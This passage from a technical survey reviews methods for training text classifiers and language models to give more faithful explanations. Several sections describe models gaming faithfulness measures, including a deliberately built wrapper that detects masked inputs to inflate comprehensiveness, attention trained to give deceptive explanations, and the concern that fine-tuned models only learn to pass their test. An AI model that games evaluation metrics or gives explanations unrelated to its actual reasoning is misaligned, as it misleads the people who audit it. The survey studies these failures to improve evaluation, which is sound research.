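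$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = -\sum_c \hat y_c \log \hat y^S_c + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, r^S)$$

Training first updates the student, then adjusts the classifier's attention so that the updated student would imitate the classifier better. Xie and colleagues test the student without explanations.

The fourth criterion, consistency, requires similar explanations for texts that the model represents similarly. With $H_i$ as the hidden state of text $i$ averaged over all layers, the loss for two texts is

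$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(r_i \,\|\, r_j)}{\lVert H_i - H_j \rVert_2 + \epsilon}$$

A model could reduce this loss to zero by giving every text the same explanation, for instance by always highlighting the first few positions. Xie and colleagues instead measure success by the rank correlation between distances in hidden states and distances in explanations, which would detect this problem.

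They tested three language models on IMDB, SNLI and SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and ran each experiment five times. The table gives the IMDB results for ELECTRA, a pretrained transformer similar to BERT. The models in each row were trained only for that row's criterion. SMaT is an earlier method that learns only how to weight the attention heads.

| Criterion | Average attention | LIME | SMaT | IvRA, softmax | IvRA, sparsemax | Change in accuracy, points |
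|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.911 | 0.828 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.944 | −0.4 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.115 | 0.139 | 0.275 | 0.323 | 0.273 | −2.3 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.157 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.132 | 0.040 | −0.2 |
| Consistency | 0.302 | 0.338 | 0.340 | 0.378 | 0.366 | −7.8 |

On SNLI, comprehensiveness rose from 0.099 with average attention to 0.427, and sufficiency improved from 0.514 to 0.220 (lower is better). On SQuAD, the lead over SMaT in comprehensiveness narrowed to 0.005 (0.126 against 0.121). Consistency came with lower accuracy on all three datasets, including a drop of 10.4 points on SQuAD.

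All these scores measure the criterion the model was trained on. The vector $r$ also summarizes attention across the whole network, so a high score for a word still applies to positions whose hidden states may contain information from other words.

### Robust predictions first, then aligned attention

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, leave the erasure scores out of the loss. Their method, REGEX, assumes that explanations are unreliable partly because the classifier itself is fragile, and adds two terms to make it more robust. Virtual adversarial training searches for the tiny change $\delta$ to the word embeddings that alters the prediction most, then penalizes that alteration. Input-gradient regularization penalizes the size of the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the embeddings $x$, along with the size of the parameters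 $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{at}} = \max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gr}} = \Big\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}}{\partial x} \Big\rVert_2 + \lVert \theta \rVert_2$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between two predictions. This would plausibly help explanations by making the classifier's response smoother, so that the gradient stays accurate for larger changes. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while an erasure test makes a large one.

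The other half of REGEX uses the classifier's own attributions as a teacher. It ranks the words with integrated gradients, masks the lowest 15% to produce a second text $\tilde x$, and pulls the attention for both texts towards the attribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{kl}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{att}(x) \,\|\, \mathrm{IG}(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{att}(\tilde x) \,\|\, \mathrm{IG}(x)\big)$$

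The attention here is the average weight that BERT's first position gives to each other position. The full loss is a weighted sum of all the terms, and training takes 2.1 times as long as usual.

Li and colleagues compared REGEX with ordinary fine-tuning on six review datasets. They also scored random highlights, which allows a fairer comparison between the two classifiers. The table, calculated from their results, shows how much each ranking beat random highlights in comprehensiveness.

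| Dataset | Attention, base | Attention, REGEX | Attention × gradient, base | Attention × gradient, REGEX | Integrated gradients, base | Integrated gradients, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Yelp | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Amazon, digital music | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
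| Amazon, pantry | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Amazon, instruments | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Attention multiplied by its gradient improved on every dataset. Plain attention, which is what a heat map usually shows, improved clearly on the first three datasets but ended up worse than random highlights on two of the three Amazon datasets.

The raw sufficiency scores, which Li and colleagues rescale so that higher is better, are more misleading. On the instrument reviews, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.17 to 0.58, but the score for random highlights also rose, from 0.16 to 0.52. Most of the gain for integrated gradients therefore came from the classifier becoming more confident about fragments of any kind.

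The gains mostly carried over to reviews from other sources. When a classifier trained on SST was tested on IMDB reviews, REGEX raised the comprehensiveness of attention × gradient from 0.54 to 0.75, while that of random highlights fell from 0.23 to 0.19. In some cases scores got worse. For example, the same classifier's sufficiency on Yelp reviews fell from 0.56 to 0.51. F1 stayed within a point of the base model's on SST, IMDB and Yelp and rose slightly on the Amazon data, but a classifier trained on music reviews lost 3.6 points on pantry reviews.

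An ablation on SST shows which half of the method matters.

| Training | Sufficiency, attention × gradient | Comprehensiveness, attention × gradient | Comprehensiveness, attention | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 90.1 |
| REGEX | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 89.7 |
| Robustness terms only | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 85.2 |
| Masking and alignment only | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 90.6 |
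| REGEX without virtual adversarial training | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.21 | – |
| REGEX without input-gradient regularization | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.25 | – |

The robustness terms account for nearly all the improvement in attention × gradient. Aligning attention with attributions achieved little by itself and lowered comprehensiveness. Combining it with the robustness terms did help plain attention, and prevented the 4.9-point drop in F1 that those terms caused alone. Removing only virtual adversarial training lowered sufficiency more than removing both robustness terms. Li and colleagues suspect that the two robustness terms interact, but also mention random variation as a possible explanation. They ran the ablation only on this dataset.

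They also tested whether explanations depend on a classifier's random initial parameters. They trained four classifiers that differed only in those parameters and took the top 25% of words from each. For each pair, they divided the number of shared words by the number that either classifier had chosen. The average over the six pairs rose from 0.36 with ordinary training to 0.49 with REGEX, while two random selections would score about 0.14. A classifier with an untrained output layer scored about 0.20 against the trained ones under both methods, so REGEX increased agreement among trained classifiers without making them more like an untrained one. The increase is encouraging, but two classifiers that rely on different words should have different explanations.

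### Improving the score without improving the explanation

A classifier trained to raise a faithfulness score can do so in two ways. It can rely more on the highlighted words, or it can learn to recognize texts with missing words and treat them differently. Hsia and colleagues inflated their comprehensiveness scores with a program that only recognizes such texts and treats them differently.

The program wraps an ordinary BERT classifier. A second BERT model, the case detector, predicts whether an input is an intact text, the highlighted words alone, or the text without them. The wrapper sends intact texts to the ordinary classifier. It reports complete confidence in the original label for the highlighted words alone, and zero confidence in that label for the remaining text. On film reviews, the detector was right about 85 to 94% of the time, depending on the explanation method. The wrapper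 raised the comprehensiveness of even random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65. Without the wrapper, the best real explanation method, LIME, scored 0.38.

Hsia and colleagues cheated on purpose, but ordinary training might also find such a solution, because the comprehensiveness loss rewards a classifier for being less confident about texts with gaps, and its encoder can learn to notice gaps without a separate detector. An experiment by Chan and colleagues suggests that this happens to some extent. They trained classifiers on SST with the faithfulness losses but gave them rationales unrelated to the classifiers' reasoning.

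| Rationale used in training and testing | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, no faithfulness losses | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Words that people marked | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Words that people did not mark | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 |

After training, random words scored higher on comprehensiveness than integrated gradients, a real attribution method, had scored without training. Words that people had left unmarked scored as well as the words they had marked. Sufficiency was harder to inflate, since random words and unmarked words both scored worse on it than integrated gradients had without training. If a model was trained for comprehensiveness, a high comprehensiveness score alone is therefore very weak evidence that its explanations are faithful.

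Chan and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on SST on tasks they had not been trained for, such as detecting hate speech. The classifiers performed very poorly, with an F1 of about 10, but their erasure scores stayed good. Sufficiency was 0.115 for a separately trained extractor and 0.245 for integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier. Chan and colleagues take these scores as evidence that faithfulness generalizes. An explanation of a wrong prediction can be faithful, but a learned response to missing words would also carry over to new texts and could produce the same scores.

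### Measures left out of training

The usual reply to this objection is to train on one measure and test on others. In another ablation on SST, Chan and colleagues trained the shared-encoder version with only one of its two faithfulness losses at a time. For comparison, a separate extractor trained only on human marks scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness (higher is better) and 0.255 on sufficiency (lower is better). Training for comprehensiveness alone gave 0.350 and 0.310, so sufficiency was worse than without any faithfulness loss. Training for sufficiency alone gave 0.166 and 0.152, a large improvement in sufficiency and a small one in comprehensiveness. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but it gives little sign that training for one measure improves a common property underlying both.

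Xie and colleagues trained IvRA on every combination of their four criteria. Each criterion scored lower than in a model trained for it alone, and consistency conflicted most with the rest. They interpret this as evidence that the criteria compete. A developer also needs to know whether training for one criterion, such as simulatability, improves another, such as comprehensiveness, compared with no such training. These results don't show that. Their closest test is of plausibility, which they never trained for. They measured how well the explanations' word scores separated words that people had marked in film reviews from the other words, where 0.5 is chance. Training for simulatability gave 0.78 and training for sufficiency 0.72, compared with 0.68 for average attention. Training for comprehensiveness gave 0.62, so the model with the most comprehensive explanations had less plausible ones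 than average attention produced.

REGEX also passes a more relevant test, in which Li and colleagues trained new classifiers on only the highlighted words in each text. The new classifiers had not learned the original classifier's response to gaps, so the wrapper's trick would not raise scores here. When the highlights were the top 20% of words by attention × gradient, the new classifier's F1 on SST was 88.9 with REGEX's highlights and 87.7 with the base model's. On Yelp, the scores were 96.3 and 94.0. These gains are much smaller than the gains in erasure scores. When the highlights were chosen by attention alone, REGEX improved the results on SST but worsened them on Yelp. The test shows that the highlighted words predict the label, but not whether the original classifier used them.

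A separate judge model can fail for the same reason. EVAL-X, a model trained on randomly masked texts, was designed to catch explanations that merely encode the predicted label. Hsia and colleagues chose the ten words in each film review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data, without looking inside the classifier. EVAL-X assigned the correct label to 83.7% of these word lists, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% for the lists to pass. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also aren't independent of each other, since both depend on the classifier's response to missing words.

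It is therefore better to choose a final test that a classifier can't pass through the same shortcut. The pointing test that Wang and colleagues used removes no words. Another option is to replace a highlighted word with an ordinary word of the opposite meaning, which leaves no gap for the classifier to recognize. Hsia and colleagues set a stricter standard for benchmarks, which is that any serious effort to raise the score should bring the improvement people wanted. They conclude that neither the ERASER measures nor EVAL-X meets it.

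### Language models that explain their labels in words

A language model can classify a text and then answer a question about which word mattered most. The answer is also generated text, so it need not match the computation that produced the label. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to give more faithful answers. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an instruction-following model from 2023.

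To create the training targets, they replaced each word $w$ in a text with a redaction marker and measured how far the probability of the model's own label $\hat y$ fell:

$$I(w) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w}), \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w I(w)$$

The word $w^*$ then became the correct answer in three styles of explanation. The model had to name it (attribution), copy the text with it redacted (redaction), or replace it so that the label would change (counterfactual). Doi and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if the model's label changes when they edit the text as the explanation indicates.

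The targets are called pseudo-faithful because there is no true explanation to copy. They are only more likely to pass the test than the model's original answers. On tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset, 34.2% of the attribution targets for the smaller model passed, compared with 12.4% of its original answers. The targets also describe the model as it was before training, and training then changes it.

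The table shows the share of explanations that passed before and after training in each style, excluding answers that broke the format rules. The AG News task is to sort headlines by topic.

| Model | Task | Attribution, before | Attribution, after | Redaction, before | Redaction, after | Counterfactual, before | Counterfactual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Sentiment140 | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.102 | 0.271 | 0.173 | 0.241 |
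| 7B | SNLI | 0.199 | 0.457 | 0.244 | 0.355 | 0.076 | 0.170 |
| 7B | AG News | 0.248 | 0.199 | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.087 | 0.249 |
| 13B | Sentiment140 | 0.140 | 0.255 | 0.110 | 0.204 | 0.303 | 0.595 |
| 13B | SNLI | 0.177 | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.306 | 0.243 | 0.192 |
| 13B | AG News | 0.185 | 0.281 | 0.149 | 0.265 | 0.049 | 0.417 |

The share of explanations that passed rose in 15 of 18 cases, although most still failed. Training on correct labels instead of explanations brought little or no improvement in most cases, so extra training on the task doesn't account for the gains.

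Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in classification accuracy, but their figures include some large drops. After attribution training, the larger model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on AG News and from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI, and the smaller model's fell from 75.0% to 53.2% on AG News. If training has also made a model's predictions less confident, they may change more readily when a word is removed, which would raise the faithfulness score without improving the explanations.

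Attribution training generalized best. With no limit on how many words the models could name, the share that passed on Sentiment140 rose from 0.216 to 0.451 for the smaller model and from 0.234 to 0.435 for the larger one. The larger model, trained only on tweets, also improved by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on AG News. Redaction and counterfactual training didn't reliably improve results on new tasks.

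Transfer between explanation styles is the most useful evidence against the objection that the models had only learned to pass their test. On Sentiment140, models trained only to name the important word also became better at counterfactual explanations, which rewrite the text so that the model's own label changes. The attribution targets and the attribution test both use the redaction marker, but counterfactual explanations are ordinary sentences without it.

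Doi and colleagues also examined the words the models chose, to check whether the models were using a fixed trick. After attribution training on tweets, the larger model often named "not", "hate" and "love" when it explained sentiment, and "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" when it explained news topics. They suggest that this variety is a sign of a general ability. The variety is weak evidence, because the model had to pick words from the text, and headlines rarely contain "hate" or "love". A model that simply named the most striking word in any text would produce similar lists.

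## Steering attention with sparsity, heuristics or human rationales

Developers can train attention weights directly so that a heat map of them highlights sensible words. This takes less compute than training on an erasure score, as UNIREX and IvRA do, because the extra loss depends only on the attention weights and doesn't require running the classifier again with words removed. The resulting heat maps look more sensible, but in several recent experiments, other attributions suggest that the classifier still relied on much the same words as before.

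### Three losses on the attention weights

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) compared three such losses on a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer, the kind of classifier used in the 2019 studies. Each loss is added to the classification loss with a weight $\lambda$.

An entropy penalty makes the attention sparse:

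$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \log_T \alpha_t$$

Taking logarithms to base $T$ keeps the penalty between 0, when one word has all the attention, and 1, when all words have equal weights. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on "a superb film" give a penalty of 0.58. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give the same penalty, because it does not depend on which word gets the most attention.

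The second loss pulls attention towards a heuristic map $\pi$, a set of weights that a simple rule assigns to the words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{heuristic}} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \alpha)$$

Nguyen and colleagues' rule favours nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up 73% of the words people marked in the e-SNLI inference data and over 53% in two classification datasets. For classification, the rule weights each word by how often annotators marked it, so this version still needs some annotation.

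The third loss uses the marks themselves, with $r_t = 1$ for a marked word and 0 for any other. Several words can have a mark of 1, but attention weights must sum to 1, and supervising them directly didn't work in these experiments. Nguyen and colleagues therefore applied a sigmoid to each attention score, $\beta_t = \sigma(a_t)$, which can be close to 1 for many words at once, and measured its overlap with the marks:

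$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \beta_t r_t}{\sum_t \beta_t + \sum_t r_t - \sum_t \beta_t r_t}$$

The paper gives only the fraction, without subtracting it from 1, but minimizing the fraction would reward disagreement. If the $\beta$ values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 and only "superb", which has the 0.9, is marked, the loss is 1 − 0.9/1.2 = 0.25. A model that gave every word a score near zero would have an overlap loss close to 1, whereas its average error over all words would be low because most words are unmarked.

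### More plausible heat maps, up to a point

Nguyen and colleagues tested the losses on e-SNLI, the HateXplain hate speech data and Yelp-Hat, a set of 3,482 restaurant reviews. They report that the entropy penalty and the human marks both brought attention closer to the marked words on all three, though they call the gain from the entropy penalty marginal. The heuristic helped on e-SNLI and did even better than the human marks on Yelp-Hat. It hardly helped on HateXplain, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. Its benefit is limited because attention that copies a heuristic ends up about as plausible as the heuristic.

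Too much sparsity lowered the F-score on e-SNLI from 0.815 to around 0.793. At $\lambda = 0.06$, in an example about two children on a rug, the attention kept only the word "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other.

The score fell surprisingly little. This classifier predicts from the attention-weighted hidden states alone, and the words "with" and "rug" aren't enough to decide whether one sentence implies another. If the attention was as concentrated on most other pairs, the hidden states that still received attention must have contained information from much of both sentences. Sparse attention would then have produced a simple heat map without making the prediction depend on fewer words. Another possible reason for the small drop is that some SNLI labels are easy to guess from a few typical words.

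Supervision with human marks lowered the F-score on e-SNLI, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the annotation instructions. For example, annotators did not highlight words that the two sentences shared, although a classifier may need them. The number of LSTM layers affected plausibility more than the choice of loss did. Under all three losses, attention agreed less with the marks when the model had three or five layers instead of one. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the heat maps only for plausibility, so their results don't show whether any became more faithful.

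### Word salience from an unsupervised algorithm

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, avoided annotation altogether. Their loss, SaLoss, is the keyword penalty that Wang and colleagues used in their comparison with B-cos networks. It takes its target from TextRank, an algorithm that finds keywords by linking words that occur near each other and repeatedly passing scores along the links:

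$$\sigma_i = (1-d) + d \sum_{j \to i} \frac{\sigma_j}{n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of links from word $j$, and $d = 0.85$. A word scores highly if it has many neighbours, especially ones that also score highly. The algorithm doesn't use the label. SaLoss normalizes the scores and penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, \sigma)$, where $\alpha$ is the average attention from BERT's special classification position in the last layer. The two arguments are in the opposite order from the heuristic loss above, so this penalty is largest when attention falls on words with low salience.

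The table gives the average fraction of words that Chrysostomou and Aletras had to delete before the label changed. Lower is better.

| Ranking | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | MultiRC | SemEval tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, base model | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Attention, base model | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Attention, SaLoss | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
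| Input × gradient, base model | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Input × gradient, SaLoss | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients, base model | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, SaLoss | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

With a fourth ranking included (attention multiplied by its gradient), the fraction fell in 19 of 20 comparisons, while F1 dropped by at most two points. These results overstate the gain because Chrysostomou and Aletras chose the strength of the loss by this same measure on the development data, and because they give no random ranking for the SaLoss models. Nearly every ranking improved, so the classifiers may simply have become easier to flip. That could explain all of the improvement on the tweets, where attention gained no more than the gradient methods. It is less likely to explain the improvement on SST and MultiRC,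 where attention gained much more. On AG News, attention got worse.

They also trained new classifiers on only the words with the most attention, as Li and colleagues later did with REGEX. With the top 20% of words, taking the words from SaLoss models raised F1 from 0.83 to 0.87 on SST and from 0.48 to 0.53 on the tweets, but hardly changed it on the other datasets. When the words came from a control that pulled attention towards equal weights, F1 was 0.82 on SST and 0.43 on the tweets, so TextRank's choice of words mattered, at least for finding words that predict the label.

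### Sparse over hidden states, not over words

Developers can also make attention sparse without a penalty by replacing the softmax with sparsemax, the function that lets IvRA set weights to exactly zero. It maps the attention scores $a$ to the nearest set of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1:

$$\alpha = \underset{p \in \Delta}{\arg\min}\ \lVert p - a \rVert_2^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of all such weights. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, asked whether this helps to identify the words behind a decision. They measured importance by gradients, once for the hidden states and once for the input words, and calculated the rank correlation of each with attention.

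| Model and dataset | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| LSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Sparse attention identified the important hidden states almost perfectly, largely because a hidden state with a weight of zero can't affect the prediction. Its effect on the correlation between attention and word importance depended on the dataset. The correlation fell on IMDB, barely changed on 20 Newsgroups, and rose for the LSTM on SST.

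The gap arose because each selected hidden state still mixed many words. Meister and colleagues measured how widely the gradient influence on each hidden state was spread over the input words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. In the LSTM on IMDB, the spread was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. They also conclude that sparser attention spreads importance more widely over the input words, but the negative correlations in their table imply the opposite, so that claim is best set aside. They mention one contrary study, in which Treviso and Martins found that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions.

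More recent work applies sparsity inside the network, so that a hidden state has fewer ways to pick up information from other words. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes two small four-layer transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both get the sums right, but the ordinary one spreads its attention widely. The sparse one attends to the two digits it has to add, and in the next layer to the carry only when there is one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have since fine-tuned trained language models in a similar way. Sparsity inside the network seems a better idea than making only the final weights sparse, but an addition task can't show whether it gives faithful heat maps for text classification.

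### Moving attention without changing what the classifier uses

A leaky classifier is the easiest kind to supervise. In the earlier example of one, raising the attention on "superb" from 0.8 to 0.98 moves the probability of a positive label only from 0.911 to 0.916. In general, the effect of an attention score $a_t$ on the output logit $\bar z$ is

$$\frac{\partial \bar z}{\partial a_t} = \alpha_t (z_t - \bar z)$$

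which is close to zero when all the per-word logits are alike. The classification loss then hardly resists any change to the attention, and the rationale loss can put it wherever the annotators' marks are. The new heat map will match the marks and still have almost no effect on the prediction. Pruthi and colleagues had shown in 2020 that developers can train attention to give deceptive explanations, and supervision with sincere human marks can mislead in the same way.

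Transformers give the classifier even more freedom, because the supervised weights are a small part of the network. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on HateXplain with a penalty on the squared difference between one eighth-layer head's attention and annotators' marks. An F1 score based on how many explanations overlapped substantially with the marks was 0.539, compared with 0.130 for an ordinary BERT. Classification F1 barely changed (0.682 against 0.674).

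The paper describes the new explanations as more faithful, but the evidence is mixed. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, while comprehensiveness worsened from 0.447 to 0.417. Eilertsen and colleagues also found that supervising any one head in layers 6 to 11 gave about the same results. They see this as robustness, but it may equally mean that no single head in those layers matters much to the prediction, in which case the supervised head's weights are a poor explanation.

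Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, directly tested whether a supervised classifier comes to rely on the marked words. They trained BigBird on SST from 15 random starting points and scored the input words with several attribution methods, only one of which they had supervised. If the classifier relies more on the marked words, the other methods should also give those words higher scores. The methods included attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers, and ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the network.

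The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so 50 is chance. Joint training adds the rationale loss to the classification loss. Constrained training requires the classifier to bring the rationale loss close to its lowest achievable value. The last two columns give F1 on SST and on full-length film reviews from another dataset.

| Supervised attribution | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, full reviews |
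|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 93.6 | 93.1 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 93.4 | 90.6 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 90.8 | 89.6 |
| Input × gradient, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 90.6 | 75.8 |

Supervising the top layer's attention greatly changed that attention, but of the other attributions, only ALTI changed noticeably. Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer separately and found that only the top one had changed. The lower layers can determine the label from any words, which leaves the top layer's attention free to satisfy the rationale loss.

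Rollout and input × gradient depend on every layer, so a loss on them is harder to satisfy superficially. Under joint training, the rationale loss on these two stayed high and barely changed. Under constrained training, all the attributions moved towards the marked words, but F1 on SST fell by more than two points. Classifiers that relied more on the marked words also did worse on other datasets, which contradicts the usual argument that training on human rationales helps a classifier generalize.

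### Random words as a control

Rationale supervision sometimes improves accuracy, but the gain may not come from the words the annotators chose. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by supervising attention with randomly chosen words, taken from outside the human rationale where possible. The random words often helped as much as the human ones, particularly with small training sets. With 200 SST sentences, BERT reached an F1 of 0.86 with human rationales and 0.89 with random words under one of the losses. Without attention supervision it scored 0.37, not much better than always choosing one label, so the extra loss helped mostly by preventing training from failing.

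Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that attention supervision acts as noise that prevents overfitting. They trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which a classifier can only memorize. Ordinary classifiers soon began memorizing them, but those with attention supervision did not, whether humans had chosen the supervising words or they were random.

Their attribution results agree with those of Ferreira and colleagues. On the full SST data, human rationales raised the agreement between BERT's attention and the marked words from 0.49 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, but agreement between SHAP scores and the same words fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

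Human rationales did have an advantage when the training data contained a misleading cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a cue in some of 500 film reviews by ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They tested BERT on untouched reviews and on reviews with the cue reversed. The table gives F1 for supervision with a squared-error loss.

| Training reviews with the cue | Untouched, none | Untouched, human | Untouched, random | Reversed, none | Reversed, human | Reversed, random |
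|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When the punctuation cue appeared in 75% of training reviews, human rationales raised F1 on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while using random words instead had almost no effect. The classifier had evidently learned more from the reviews' wording. But when the punctuation contradicted the wording, its predictions still matched the punctuation nearly every time. A heat map from this classifier could therefore highlight "superb" in a review that it labelled negative because of the question marks.

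SHAP's agreement with the marked words did not reflect the improvement either. An unsupervised attribution can therefore fail to show a real change in what the classifier uses, perhaps because a few punctuation marks hardly affect a ranking of several hundred words. This makes unchanged attributions weaker evidence that the classifier still relies on the same features, including in the study by Ferreira and colleagues, although several methods agreed there.

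The effect on accuracy also varies widely between models. Kamp and colleagues supervised last-layer attention in four transformers on 14 tasks. In eight of these, the model only has to detect whether a sentence contains a certain kind of phrase or name.

| Model | Tasks with a higher average score | Of these, consistent across runs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 43% |
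| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0% |

The consistency figures are rough because each setting had only three runs. BERT improved most clearly at recognizing arguments on topics absent from the training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Kamp and colleagues had no random-word control, so some of these gains may also come from noise.

### A language model in place of annotators

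*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) replaces the annotators with a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method gives the model a text, the task instructions and the list of possible labels, masks some of the words, and records the probability $p_i$ of the correct label. After $n$ such trials it fits one score per word:

$$w = \underset{w}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - w^\top m_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad z_i = -\frac{1}{\log p_i}$$

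where $m_i$ has a 1 for each word kept in trial $i$ and a 0 for each word masked. This resembles LIME, but showing the model all the labels is meant to favour words that separate similar ones. In a request to check an alarm, "alarm" also fits the label for setting one, and "check" tells the two apart. The full method merges these scores with LIME scores from the same language model and with integrated gradients from a previously trained classifier. It then trains RoBERTa so that its own integrated gradients match the result.

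On Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions labelled with 77 types, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.5%. Comprehensiveness, as a percentage of the original confidence, rose from 56.7 to 68.2, and sufficiency, where lower is better, fell from 35.9 to 24.0. As with SaLoss, these erasure gains lack a random ranking for comparison. Accuracy on deliberately misleading questions rose from 70.3% to 85.0%, but this test is biased in the method's favour because the method's own keywords determined how the questions were altered.

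Supervising integrated gradients, whose values depend on the whole network, is more promising than supervising attention. But the scores used for supervision describe which words matter for Llama, and RoBERTa may need different words.

### When the annotation is worth its cost

Human rationales are worth collecting when a developer knows or suspects that the training data contain a misleading cue, or has few labelled texts and expects to use the classifier on new topics. Even then, a sensible first step is to mark a few hundred texts and train three classifiers, one without marks, one with the human marks and one with randomly marked words. If the random marks work as well as the human ones, more annotation will probably add nothing. When several people have marked the same text, keeping every word that any of them chose may work better than keeping only the words they all chose, as Kamp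 and colleagues mostly found on HateXplain.

Marking words only to improve a heat map is harder to justify. *Learning to Explain* (2026) defends the practice, arguing that erasure tests are so unreliable that agreement with human rationales is the more principled standard for high-stakes uses. The criticisms of erasure tests are fair, but agreement with human rationales does not measure faithfulness. A moderator who reviews a hate speech decision needs to know whether the classifier reacted to a slur or to the mention of a minority, and a heat map trained to highlight slurs will highlight the slur in both cases.

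Any classifier with supervised attention therefore needs a test that changes the words. The developer should mask the human-marked words in one copy of each text and the same number of unmarked words in another, then compare how far the prediction falls. If supervision changed which words the classifier uses, the difference between the two falls should be larger than in the base model. This test also needs the masked fine-tuning from the earlier protocol for comparing a base and a regularized model. The developer can follow that protocol to check the heat map itself. If there is a known cue, the developer should also reverse it, as Herrewijnen and colleagues did with the punctuation, because masking the marked words can't reveal that an unmarked cue overrides them.

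## Choosing a method, setting its strength and counting the cost in accuracy

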